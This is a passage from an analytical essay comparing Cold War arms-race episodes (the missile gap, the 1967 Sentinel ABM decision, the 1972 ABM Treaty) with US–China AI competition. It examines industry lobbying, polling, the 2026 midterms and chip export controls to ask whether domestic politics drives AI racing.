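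Soviet leaders had made the error more likely. In February 1959, Nikita Khrushchev falsely claimed that the Soviet Union was mass-producing ICBMs, and American analysts accepted the claim that year. Khrushchev wanted the prestige and bargaining power of a large missile force without paying for one. His claim gave American politicians who wanted more missiles some of their best evidence.

When analysts began to doubt the gap, Congress became suspicious of them. In January 1960 the defence secretary, Thomas Gates, said that the estimates were now based on what the Soviet Union intended to build instead of what it could build. A week later, at a hearing chaired by Johnson, senators asked the CIA director, Allen Dulles, why the "yardstick" had changed. Dulles insisted that the new figures also reflected new evidence. The Admiralty had done the opposite in 1909, judging Germany by what it could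 build. Officials can defend a high estimate made this way as prudent, but to defend a lower one they have to explain why the rival would not build as much as it could.

Satellite photographs eventually settled the question. The first successful Corona reconnaissance mission, in August 1960, photographed more Soviet territory than all the earlier U-2 spy plane flights. The following spring, Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, reported that Khrushchev was bluffing. In September 1961 the intelligence agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers (Office of the Historian, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, 1961). The Air Force still disagreed. By then the United States had about 40 operational ICBMs, and the Soviet Union actually had four.

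Kennedy had campaigned on the gap and won. In February 1961 his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters that he had found no sign of a gap, and the White House denied that he had reached that conclusion. In March, Kennedy asked Congress to speed up the submarine missile programme and double the capacity to produce Minuteman, a new land-based missile. The American build-up continued after the September estimate, and by 1967 the United States had 1,000 Minuteman missiles in place. McNamara said publicly that year that the country had bought many more nuclear weapons than it needed because it had feared a Soviet build-up that did not happen.

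The defence of the build-up is that Soviet secrecy was real, Khrushchev was making threats over Berlin, and underestimating Soviet forces could have been disastrous. Bird and Bird call the estimates reasonable although wrong. This is a good argument for developing missiles quickly in 1957 and hedging until 1961, but it does not explain why the United States planned such a large force after it could count Soviet launchers. A president might still have wanted some margin against future Soviet production, but Kennedy had promised to close a gap, and the Air Force and its allies in Congress wanted even more missiles. Judged by external need, the later stages of the build-up were probably suboptimal.

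According to the CIA's *Part II Soviet Strategic Force Development from Intentions and Capabilities*, American analysts later in the 1960s underestimated how much Soviet leaders would sacrifice to match American missiles. After years of predicting too many Soviet missiles, the analysts predicted too few. By October 1972 the Soviet Union had about 1,500 ICBM launchers. Khrushchev's humiliation in the Cuban crisis also encouraged the Soviet build-up, so the American missiles were not its only cause.

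### The Sentinel decision of 1967

An anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system is meant to shoot down incoming missiles. By late 1966 Lyndon Johnson, now president, had several external reasons to consider one, which McNamara listed in a draft memorandum to him that December. The Soviet Union was deploying ICBMs faster than expected and building an ABM system around Moscow, and China had launched a nuclear-armed missile with a range of 400 miles. McNamara also reported that an American system might be ready for production and that the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, had again recommended deploying it.

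McNamara opposed deploying a missile defense system because the Soviet Union could defeat it by adding warheads or decoys, and both countries would then have spent a fortune to end up with the same balance. In January 1967 Johnson brought together the men who had served as presidential science adviser or as head of Pentagon research. They agreed that no system could protect the population from a Soviet attack. Johnson asked Congress for about $375 million for production but put off deployment while he sought arms talks with Moscow.

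Morton Halperin, a deputy assistant secretary of defence at the time, wrote in *The Decision to Deploy the ABM* (1972) that the ABM was "rapidly becoming a symbol of defense preparedness" (quoted in Krepon, 2009, *Hidden Agendas and Missile Defenses*). The Joint Chiefs and powerful senators wanted it. McNamara disagreed but did not want to break with the president, and Johnson did not want to face an election after refusing a defence that the Soviet Union already had.

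Republicans had begun to talk of a new missile gap. The Harvard Crimson's *A New Missile Gap Game* reported that Richard Nixon had threatened to make the ABM an issue in the 1968 presidential campaign. Johnson knew how powerful such a charge could be because he had helped make it against Eisenhower seven years earlier.

Companies also had interests in the decision. Halperin notes that the telephone company AT&T, the main contractor, depended little on military work. It wanted the contract because its defence role helped it resist an antitrust suit that would have split up the company. He thought contractors had only limited influence, mostly through supplying arguments to officials who already supported the system and rousing interest in Congress.

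The decision took most of a year. Johnson discussed arms limits with the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, in June 1967 but made no progress. That summer, according to a memorandum from Johnson's adviser Walt Rostow, McNamara drafted a speech announcing a "thin" missile defence aimed at China. When he delivered it on 18 September, he argued at length that a large defence against the Soviet Union would be futile, then announced that the United States would build a small one against China. He also warned that the "mad momentum" behind new nuclear weapons would create pressure to expand it.

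*The ABM Puzzle* (2006), the opening chapter of a later book by Halperin, describes the contradictions that followed. McNamara called the system, soon named Sentinel, a defence against China, while the Joint Chiefs and leading senators called it the start of a much larger defence against the Soviet Union. The first construction plans looked the same as they would have for the start of that larger system.

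When the Army chose Sentinel sites near large cities, residents protested in Chicago, Detroit, Seattle and Los Angeles, as Representative Sidney Yates told a hearing recorded in *Sentinel Anti-Ballistic Missile System*. Nixon replaced Sentinel in March 1969 with Safeguard, which would protect American missiles instead of cities. The Army completed one Safeguard site, in North Dakota, and shut it down within months of its becoming operational in 1975. McNamara had predicted in his speech that China would have an ICBM by the early 1970s, but China did not test a missile over the full range needed to reach most of the United States until 1980.

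Defenders of the decision could point to the Soviet system and to the failure of talks in June, which removed Johnson's stated reason for waiting. Some also thought an American system would help negotiations. In Time's *The Missing Card*, a RAND Corporation analyst said that the United States had lacked a card to play and that "This is it." But using the system as a bargaining card did not require justifying it as a defence against China, and McNamara himself said the case for deployment was marginal. Time's *The ABM* (1969) repeated a joke that Sentinel was a defence against American Republicans.

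Noble (2001), in *Rationalizing ABM in the 1960s*, compared Johnson's Sentinel missile defence system with Nixon's Safeguard and concluded that each president chose the purpose that suited his domestic needs. Johnson had to satisfy supporters of missile defence without starting an expensive race, and Nixon had to move the system away from angry suburbs. The Soviet missile force also grew quickly between the two decisions, which gave Nixon a military reason to protect American missiles. Halperin's evidence is limited too, because he wrote that some of his observations were guesses about officials' positions, and an interview study he cited as support had used him as a source.

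Even so, Sentinel is the clearest case of suboptimal arming among the four. The official in charge of the programme publicly explained why a defence against the main rival would fail, then approved a system that its supporters planned to turn into such a defence. A president who faced no election would probably have kept paying for research and waited for the talks. Domestic pressure also kept the system smaller than the Joint Chiefs wanted, because Johnson wanted to build as little as he could without appearing weak. Payne later used the term "dampening" for this kind of effect in wars.

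### Leaders who held back

Eisenhower faced much of the pressure that Kennedy and Johnson later gave in to. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, he told reporters that the satellite did not increase his concern about national security "one iota". He rejected most of the Gaither committee's programme, including its proposed shelters. When Congress voted $137 million to start producing Nike-Zeus, an early missile defence system, his administration refused to spend it.

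Eisenhower's case is close to the comparison needed to test for suboptimal arming. The constitution barred him from running again, and he saw much the same intelligence as the senators who were demanding more missiles. The studies of lame-duck leaders suggest that a president in his position would be more willing to get into disputes, but freedom from re-election seems to have made it easier for him to resist a build-up, because voters in the late 1950s were more likely to punish a leader for doing too little than for doing too much.

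Eisenhower's refusal may have other explanations. He had commanded the Allied armies in Europe, and few voters would have thought him ignorant about defence. He worried about the cost of a long rivalry and might have refused even in his first term. He also knew about secret U-2 photographs that he could not show the public. He did not resist everything, however. Bird and Bird count about a dozen strategic attack programmes that received new or faster funding at the same time after Sputnik. Eisenhower also suspended U-2 flights over the Soviet Union for sixteen months at the height of the controversy, which prolonged the uncertainty.

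His restraint may have hurt his vice-president, Nixon, who lost the 1960 election by a very small margin. The Harvard Crimson called Nixon the victim of the missile gap. Many things could have decided so close an election, but politicians seem to have concluded that the charge worked, since Nixon was ready to use it himself in 1967.

Nixon was the second counterexample. In May 1972, less than six months before he stood for re-election, he signed the ABM Treaty in Moscow. It limited the United States and the Soviet Union to two missile defence sites each, with no more than 100 interceptors at a site. The Senate approved it 88 to 2.

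Electoral pressure had produced Sentinel five years earlier, but it now favoured the treaty's limit because missile defence had lost much of its appeal. Protests had made the sites unpopular, and Safeguard had survived a Senate vote in 1969 only because the vice-president broke a tie. A summit in Moscow let Nixon campaign as a peacemaker, and his long record of anti-communism made it hard to call him soft. This fits Trager's finding that presidents can gain by acting against their party's reputation.

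External factors also explain the treaty well. Both governments could see that missile defence was expensive and easy to overwhelm, and the National Security Archive notes that Moscow had worked hard to avoid a race in it. Nixon was also giving up a weapon that many American experts thought would not work, which did him much less political harm at home than giving up something the armed forces valued would have. An agreement on offensive missiles that he signed the same day froze the number of launchers but did not limit how many warheads each missile could carry, and both countries kept adding warheads.

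### Where the comparison with AI holds

*Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022), by Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl, cited the missile gap as a warning against false claims of an AI race. Its other example was the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. Many of the project's scientists joined because they feared a German bomb, but Germany had decided against an all-out effort in June 1942. Belfield and Ruhl did not blame the scientists for starting, since nobody in the United States could have known this. They distinguished a mistaken race from an unreasonable one and recommended better intelligence as the remedy for both.

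They published the article months before the release of ChatGPT, and thought fears of an "AI gap" with China were overblown because the United States and its allies led in chips, research and talent. That judgement was about 2022 and doesn't settle how close the rivalry is now. Their warning about measurement has held up better. They cited the AI researcher Missy Cummings, who argued that a country can fake advances in AI fairly easily, and that rivals may then spend heavily to copy abilities that do not exist. Khrushchev similarly exaggerated Soviet missile strength, though he had to hide the absence of launch sites from satellites.

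The error of 1909 may be the closest parallel. The Admiralty could see Krupp's factories and inferred how quickly Germany would finish ships. An intelligence agency today may be able to count a rival's chips and data centres, but it could make the same mistake by assuming that they will all produce powerful AI at full speed. Faulty chips, a shortage of electricity or a mistaken research approach might slow the rival, as late armour plate slowed German shipbuilding. The agency could also underestimate a rival that had found a way to do more with fewer chips.

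Industrial interests in AI resemble those in earlier arms races. In 1909 the Admiralty depended partly on arms makers for news about German arms makers. Governments now learn much of what they know about AI from companies that sell it, and those companies may want contracts, looser rules or protection from foreign competitors. As the AT&T case shows, a firm's motive may have little to do with the weapon itself. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) raises a further concern about the claims firms make for their own products, arguing that people in AI have borrowed terms such as "red-teaming" and "safety cases" from established engineering practice to support claims that nobody can verify.

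Officials can discount a claim from an interested company, as the Admiralty did with Mulliner, but an interested source may still be right. Dawson's firm also had an interest, and his report from the ice was accurate. In 1960 the Army and Navy were protecting their budgets, and their estimates came closest to the truth. Officials can decide which claims to check by asking who gains from them, but they need independent evidence to find out which are wrong.

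### Where the comparison breaks

The earlier weapons existed because governments ordered them. If Johnson had refused to buy Sentinel, AT&T would not have built it for private customers. By contrast, private companies develop most advanced AI for their own customers, so a president cannot stop the technology from advancing just by declining to start a crash programme. Holding back would require rules that restrict those companies, which is politically harder than leaving an item out of the budget.

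Civilian use makes this harder still. CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022) points out that a complete ban on military AI is probably infeasible because AI, unlike landmines or missiles, has many uses outside the armed forces. No civilian work depended on Sentinel, and the people who lived near its sites had good reason to oppose it. A limit on AI could take a useful product away from many voters. But a limit only on AI in nuclear command or weapons would affect few of them, and the politics might look more like those of 1972.

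Spending is also a less reliable sign of an arms race in AI. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) argued that military spending on AI was too low to meet the usual test of an arms race. But private companies pay for much of the work, so measuring spending could miss a large build-up or mistake commercial competition for military competition.

The greatest difference is that nobody can count AI capability as analysts counted battleships and launchers. CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* notes that in earlier races a simple count of ships, missiles or bombers indicated who was ahead. The counts were often wrong, but later evidence could correct them. By 1912 anyone could see how many dreadnoughts Germany had. The missile gap was harder to disprove because analysts had to show that launchers did not exist anywhere in a vast country, but satellites eventually covered enough of it. Satellite photographs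 of a data centre cannot show what model is running inside or how capable it is. If a politician claims in 2026 that a rival is about to pull ahead, evidence like the September 1961 estimate may never emerge to contradict the claim. Even if it does, it may come after a government has promised a build-up that it does not want to cancel, as happened with Kennedy's missile programme.

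## Has domestic politics pushed the United States to race on AI?

Domestic politics seems to have affected how the United States competes with China over AI more than whether it competes. Politicians in both parties promise to stay ahead, and AI companies have encouraged them, but voters have not demanded a race. The Trump administration has loosened safety rules, saying this will help the United States win, but it has also let China buy American chips.

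### How the race argument spread

American fears of losing an AI race go back to 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which draws on a paper its author co-wrote with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and two others, describes how technology companies then used those fears. In 2018 senators questioned Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, after the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had misused Facebook users' data. Zuckerberg, who had been courting the Chinese government two years earlier, warned the senators that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would leave Americans behind their Chinese competitors.

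Sam Altman of OpenAI reportedly told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch". Seven years later, the congressional commission on China recommended that the United States start a Manhattan-style AI project of its own. The commission may well have reached that idea independently, but OpenAI had already used the comparison to seek government money.

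Defence contractors had a more direct interest. Palantir and Scale AI both urged the Pentagon to spend more on AI to counter China, and Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States. The Pentagon's request for AI money rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Over roughly the same period, Scale won a contract worth $249 million and Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion. In 2021 a national commission led by Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, also recommended a five-fold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending, but many of its members were industry insiders.

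Politicians in both parties now invoke competition with China over AI. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, the Democratic senator Chuck Schumer took up the phrase "Sputnik moment", a reference to the Soviet satellite that led to the missile-gap scare. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes the Republican senator Ted Cruz as saying that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". It also quotes OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which compete fiercely with one another, all citing competition with other countries in their advice to the government.

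Companies have cited the rivalry with China to argue for different policies. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told the publication Transformer that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". OpenAI's submission for the administration's AI plan mentioned China more than 30 times, and cited the rivalry as a reason to build data centres faster and relax copyright limits on training data. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that a Californian bill to require safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, used the rivalry to argue for tighter chip controls and Nvidia used it to argue for looser ones, so appeals to the rivalry give officials little help in working out what it requires.

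Critics think the companies largely invented the race. The AI Now Institute calls the arms-race framing a "critical asset" for American AI firms because it brings them government patronage. Rendall and colleagues quote Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that the story of a race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes another argument, that the real race to artificial general intelligence is between American companies. If so, they would keep racing each other even if politicians stopped mentioning China.

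This evidence shows who has promoted the race and what they stood to gain, but it doesn't show that they were wrong about China. Transformer acknowledges that some advocates sincerely believe the argument. It also discloses that its main funder is the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, which also paid for research centres whose staff helped shape President Biden's chip controls.

### What voters say they want

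In June 2026 pollsters asked 3,488 American adults how important it was for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) gives the answers, with independents who lean towards a party counted as supporters of it:

| Importance of US leadership | All adults | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely or very important | 43% | 54% | 34% |
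| Somewhat important | 34% | 32% | 35% |
| Not too or not at all important | 22% | 14% | 29% |

Only 12% of respondents thought the United States was ahead of China in AI, while 36% thought China was ahead and a third were unsure. Yet more than half of all respondents rated American leadership as somewhat important at most. Among people aged 65 or over, 56% called leadership extremely or very important, compared with 26% of those under 30.

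RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* is more favorable to the White House than Pew's survey. It concludes that the public broadly shares the administration's view of a race for dominance, and that people who know AI applications better attach more importance to winning. The two surveys may conflict less than they seem to, because 77% of Pew's respondents also thought that leadership was at least somewhat important.

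Neither question asked what people would give up to lead. When Change Research made voters choose in April 2026, a majority preferred stricter AI rules even if China might take the lead (*Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*). Republicans were more opposed to regulation than other voters. A month earlier, Jones (2026) reported in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* that more Americans supported AI guardrails and copyright protection than thought it important to lead China in technology. A coalition of artists' organisations with an interest in copyright had commissioned that poll. TIME had already reported in 2024 that a large majority of voters rejected racing ahead without domestic regulation.

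A forced choice makes the downside of safety look small, because no politician is there to argue that losing to China would be a disaster. An older experiment suggests that such arguments might not change many minds. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* gave randomly chosen groups different messages about competition with China, then asked whether the United States should invest more in military AI and whether it should cooperate with China to avoid an arms race. Most of the messages, including a nationalist one, made little difference, but a message about the risks of an arms race reduced agreement with more military investment by 27%. The survey took place in 2018, before chatbots were widely used, and reading a single paragraph influences people much less than a political campaign does.

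The polls suggest that voters would accept a race without demanding one. A politician who promises to beat China will annoy few people but will not necessarily win votes.

### Did AI decide the midterms?

Democrats won both the House and the Senate on 3 November 2026. AI companies and their investors had funded super PACs, which may spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) puts the super PACs' spending at $79 million across 68 seats in Congress and describes two opposing networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Its founding donors include Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First, which Anthropic helps to fund, wants stronger safeguards.

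The morning after the vote, White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, reported that the side backed by cryptocurrency and AI super PACs had lost nine of the twelve competitive races decided so far. These losses are weak evidence of voters' views on AI, because most of the money was not about AI. Cryptocurrency companies spent $64 million on one race, trying to keep Sherrod Brown of Ohio out of the Senate. By White's figures, AI groups supplied less than a tenth of the money that went to losing sides.

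The results also followed party more closely than views on AI. Democrats won all nine races that the industry lost. They also won two of the other three, including one in Colorado where Public First had spent against the Republican. The only Republican who won, in Nebraska, faced an independent. If voters had chosen based on AI policy, Republicans backed by Public First should have done better than those backed by Leading the Future. But Stan reports that in the closest races most Republicans lost, whichever camp had backed them.

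General swings between parties don't affect primaries, but the most expensive primary proved little because both the winner and the loser had campaigned on AI safety. In New York's 12th district, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written a state AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher.

Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) reports that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost had records its scorecard rated as favourable to AI. The number means little unless we know how many other House Republicans had the same rating. If five in six did, we would expect 12 or 13 of the 15 losers to have it even if the swing against them had nothing to do with AI.

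Polls of voters also point to a general swing. Brent Buchanan, whose firm polls for Republicans, said AI was "literally the bottom option", at 1%, when his firm asked what had driven people's votes (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). NBC's exit polls found that voters worried most about economic issues and preferred Democrats on almost everything (Knox, 2026, *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge*). CBS News (2026) also blamed the economy for the president's losses. PBS News' *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (2026) describes most voters as exhausted and exasperated by Trump.

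Public opposition to data centres is the best evidence that domestic politics can also work against racing. Voters sided against development in 40 of 41 local contests, and Mills quotes the law professor Nathaniel Persily as seeing little difference between Democratic and Republican areas. Four survey researchers argue in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) that ties to an unpopular industry may have hurt Republicans. In their August survey of 1,000 adults, 65% opposed a data centre in their own community, including 52% of Republicans. Other polls have found opposition ranging from 49%, in an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey in which 30% were neutral, to 72%, reported in EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026).

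Politicians thought data centres were an important issue. Democratic campaigns and their allies spent $140 million on advertisements against them, according to Newsweek. In South Carolina, Annie Andrews defeated a Republican she called "Data Center Darline", who had over $4 million in AI money behind her. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) notes that the Democrats who won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia had taken hard lines against data centres. Aronoff (2026), in *Did Data Centers Make the Difference for Democrats?*, makes a similar case about a surprise win in New Jersey, and Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, thinks anger about AI helped Democrats in key races.

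The 1% figure probably understates this effect, because a voter who blames a data centre for a higher electricity bill may tell a pollster that the economy decided their vote. But changing position on data centres did not reliably keep politicians in office. Governors Greg Abbott of Texas, a Republican, and Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania, a Democrat, both grew more sceptical of data centres as the election approached, but only Shapiro won.

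So the midterms were mainly a vote on the president and the cost of living, though data centres had some effect in places where people expected to live near them. The results are little evidence of what voters think about racing China. In the August survey, people who opposed data centres mostly cited the environment, noise and energy, and a voter who doesn't want one nearby may still want America to lead in AI. The results do make it hard to argue that Trump promoted AI for votes. In August he wrote that communities should refuse data centres only if they wanted to end up "backwards and poor", and he kept supporting data centres while candidates in both parties were backing away.

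### From Biden's controls to the Action Plan

The main chip controls began under Biden in October 2022, a month before the midterms. The evidence about who wrote them does not fit an electoral motive, although the timing does. Transformer, citing a report in Wired, traces the controls to a few officials who had studied AI and security at research centres or on Schmidt's commission. Some colleagues came to believe that whoever first built artificial general intelligence would gain a lasting advantage. Axios later reported that in private conversations Biden's senior officials judged every AI decision by whether it would stop China from building such a system first.

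In January 2025, a week before Biden left office, his Commerce Department issued a much broader rule that used licences to limit chip exports to most of the world. Biden would not face voters again and his party had already lost the election, so the rule comes close to showing what a leader with nothing to gain at the polls would do. He might have wanted to leave a legacy or constrain his successor, but winning votes is a poor explanation for the decision.

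Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI safety on 20 January 2025, his first day in office. DeepSeek released R1 the same day, and Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, later said that R1 proved Trump had been right to revoke the order. But R1 cannot have been the reason, because the Republican platform had promised the repeal the previous summer. The decision was quick but not impulsive, and it resembles what Payne calls a hangover from the last campaign.

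The AI Action Plan of July 2025 took six months to prepare, including a public consultation. Its first line states that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. It calls for removing regulatory barriers, building data centres faster, discouraging state AI laws and buying more AI for the government, especially the Pentagon. Companies had requested many of these measures.

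Companies also had unusually good access to the administration that wrote the plan. Sacks had invested in several AI companies, his colleague Sriram Krishnan had been a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, and Michael Kratsios, another senior technology official, had been a managing director at Scale AI. Nvidia, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta each gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund, as did Altman personally. These gifts may have mattered less than the appointments, since each was under half a percent of the $239 million the fund raised. The donations and careers are documented, but their influence on the plan is an inference. Officials who had spent their careers in technology investment could have believed in deregulation without any donor asking for it.

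### Selling chips to a rival

The United States has loosened its controls on chip sales to China, which suggests that rivalry alone does not drive American policy. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier controls, but it reversed that decision in July. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) describes the anger of national security experts, who had been promised a policy of winning. In December Trump said that Nvidia could also sell China the H200, a much more powerful chip, with the US government taking a quarter of the revenue. Rendall and colleagues treat the H200 sales as evidence that the United States has not raced consistently.

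The administration had an argument for allowing chip sales to China. Krishnan dismissed the idea that artificial general intelligence was imminent, and Sacks defined winning as a world that "runs on the American technology stack". On that view, the sales keep Chinese companies dependent on American suppliers and give China less reason to develop its own chips. Nvidia made the same argument and stood to earn billions from the sales. No public record shows whether the company persuaded the officials or they already agreed.

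The reversals came within months, and the stated reasons changed less than the policy did. The government weakened its own controls with little sign that voters wanted it to, which differs from the hasty escalation that the theories predict.

It also left Chinese AI companies another way to use restricted chips. In early 2025 the Commerce Department said it would not enforce Biden's global licensing rule and would replace it, but it published no replacement for about a year and a half. Reuters' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reports that billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips meanwhile went to data centres that Chinese AI companies used in other countries.

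### The autumn of 2026

On 12 September 2026 Amodei said that the AI industry should slow down so that safety measures could catch up. Altman and Elon Musk publicly agreed. When a reporter asked Trump about it the next day, he replied that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins", according to ABC11's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). He said some guardrails were possible but blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces". The post calling a strong and smart president the only guardrail AI needs appeared during the same few days.

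Trump spoke before his officials had met to discuss the matter. Kevin Hassett, his chief economic adviser, said meetings on the next steps would take place that week. The timing is evidence of haste, but his remarks repeated what the administration had been saying since January 2025, so they needed no new decision.

Trump's remarks are also hard to explain by votes or donors. The election was seven weeks away, Barack Obama was telling Democrats to campaign on AI, and candidates from both parties were avoiding data centres. The heads of three leading AI companies had just asked for a slower pace, and Trump could have pleased many voters and several executives by agreeing to one. Other AI investors still wanted light rules, and a slowdown might have hurt the stock market. But the simplest explanation is that he believed what he said or disliked being told what to do.

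Trump's tone then softened. On 4 October he announced a task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*, 2026). In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the country far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). But by 19 November he was telling foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026).

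Electoral calculation would produce roughly this pattern, with concessions close to the vote and a firmer line after it. But the pattern could also have other causes, since Trump had met Xi in late September and agreed to a channel for AI incidents. There is no public record of what his advisers told him. A task force is also an easy concession, because it lets a president show concern without limiting anyone.

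### The chip rule before Shenzhen

On 16 November, as Trump left for a summit with Xi in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department finally acted on overseas data centres. Companies in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil would need licences to import advanced chips. Data centres anywhere would need a licence to supply large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China (*China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks*, 2026). A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman accused Washington of abusing the concept of national security, and Beijing promised countermeasures.

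The rule came thirteen days after the midterms, too late to win votes in them. A scandal over chip smuggling better explains the timing. Since 2024, the Commerce and Justice Departments had been investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company and large buyer of Nvidia chips, as part of an inquiry into chips reaching China. Reuters described the Commerce Department as "scrambling" to look tough after reports that it had ignored smuggling.

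The process was contentious but hardly impulsive, since several departments had argued about the policy before it was announced. *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026) cites a CNN report that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had challenged Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in the White House Situation Room earlier that month. The Commerce Department said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026) also mentions divisions in the administration over sales of Nvidia's chips.

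Trump may also have wanted something to bargain with. Reuters notes that he often threatens or punishes China over technology before such meetings, but this pattern does not establish his motive. The exemption for systems that online retailers and social media companies use suggests that someone had tried to limit the damage.

Domestic politics seems to have first delayed the restriction and then hurried it. A leader who cared only about staying ahead of China would probably have closed this route in 2025, when the administration promised to replace the old rule. The restriction was instead driven by a scandal, which makes it look like diversionary escalation, although it had a reasonable security purpose. Unfortunately, it came when Chinese officials were most likely to read it as a provocation.

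### Is winning a safety policy?

The administration says that the way to make AI safe is to stay ahead of China. Trump argued in September that winning would help address the risks. Bessent wrote on social media that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other country set the global standard. House Speaker Mike Johnson wanted "some guardrails", but thought that losing the American edge would endanger national security.

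The model of Armstrong and colleagues gives some support to the case for keeping a lead, since in it a team that knows it is far ahead takes more care. A country that slowed down alone could shrink its lead and give both sides more reason to take risks. A government that distrusts China could also reasonably prefer that Americans write the rules for AI.

But a lead makes AI safer only if the leader uses it to take more care. Trump said the United States was ahead and gave this as a reason to continue at the same speed. The policy set no lead at which the country would slow down. Being first also does not prevent an accident in an American laboratory, which the executives were warning about. Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic over AI risks, proposed that the two countries slow down together, so that neither would have to do so alone.

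Critics add that the policy, which assumes China is a rival, may make it one. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel forced to race if the story of an AI race takes hold. In 2025 a Chinese participant at a meeting in Shanghai complained that the opening line of the Action Plan made it harder to argue for safety measures in China. This is one person's remark, and Chinese officials have their own reasons for building AI. The administration would reply, in line with the security dilemma, that it cannot rely on China's good intentions for national security.

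The chip sales to China damage the administration's case more than its critics do. If everything depends on staying ahead, selling a rival the means to catch up makes sense only if the administration is very confident that dependence on American chips will hold China back.

### Votes, donors, ideology or rivalry?

The desire to win votes is the weakest explanation for this record. Biden tightened export controls when he was no longer running for office, and Trump defended data centres while they were reducing support for his party. Polls show little public demand for a race that sacrifices safety. The October task force and the talk of guardrails may have been meant to win votes, but both were moves towards caution.

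Rivalry with China explains why every administration since 2017 has wanted to lead in AI and why both parties share that goal, but not why policy turned so sharply in 2025, after a change of president but no similar change in China. Nor does it explain why the government then let Nvidia sell the H200 to China.

Company interests can explain the combination of deregulation and chip sales. The two policies conflict if the aim is to beat China safely, but both make money for American technology companies. The November rule also fits, because it came when scandal had weakened Nvidia's position in Washington. A problem for this explanation is that companies disagree. Anthropic wanted tighter controls and stronger safeguards, while Nvidia wanted neither tighter controls nor Biden's licensing rule. Trump also ignored a public appeal from several AI executives in September.

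Ideology explains these policies almost as well, since people who think markets and American technology should spread everywhere would also choose deregulation and exports. Ideology and company interests are hard to separate when officials come from the companies. Minutes of meetings between Nvidia and the White House before the July and December reversals might show which mattered more. Without such records, the best reading is that rivalry made leadership the goal, while the beliefs of officials with industry backgrounds and the access of their former colleagues determined what leadership meant. The domestic political incentive comes more from donations and party support than from votes, and its clearest effect has been on safety rules. The evidence for impulsive decisions is weaker and comes mostly from Trump's statements, not from the policies that followed.

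### The new Congress and 2028

Democrats will control both houses from January 2027. The survey researchers in Talking Points Memo argue that Democrats have electoral reasons to regulate AI, and in September the party's leader in the House, Hakeem Jeffries, called for action to slow development. Trump can veto the bills they pass. Democrats may also respond to their voters' priorities with laws on electricity bills and children's safety that do not address competition with China. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic candidates, said in Newsweek that he did not see local votes as a mandate for a national ban on data centres, because some places want the investment.

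Chip sales offer Democrats a different line of attack. A candidate could accuse the administration of arming China for Nvidia's benefit, much as Kennedy used the missile gap against the Eisenhower administration. The charge would have better evidence than Kennedy's did, but it would push both parties towards tougher controls on chip sales while the American and Chinese governments are trying to talk.

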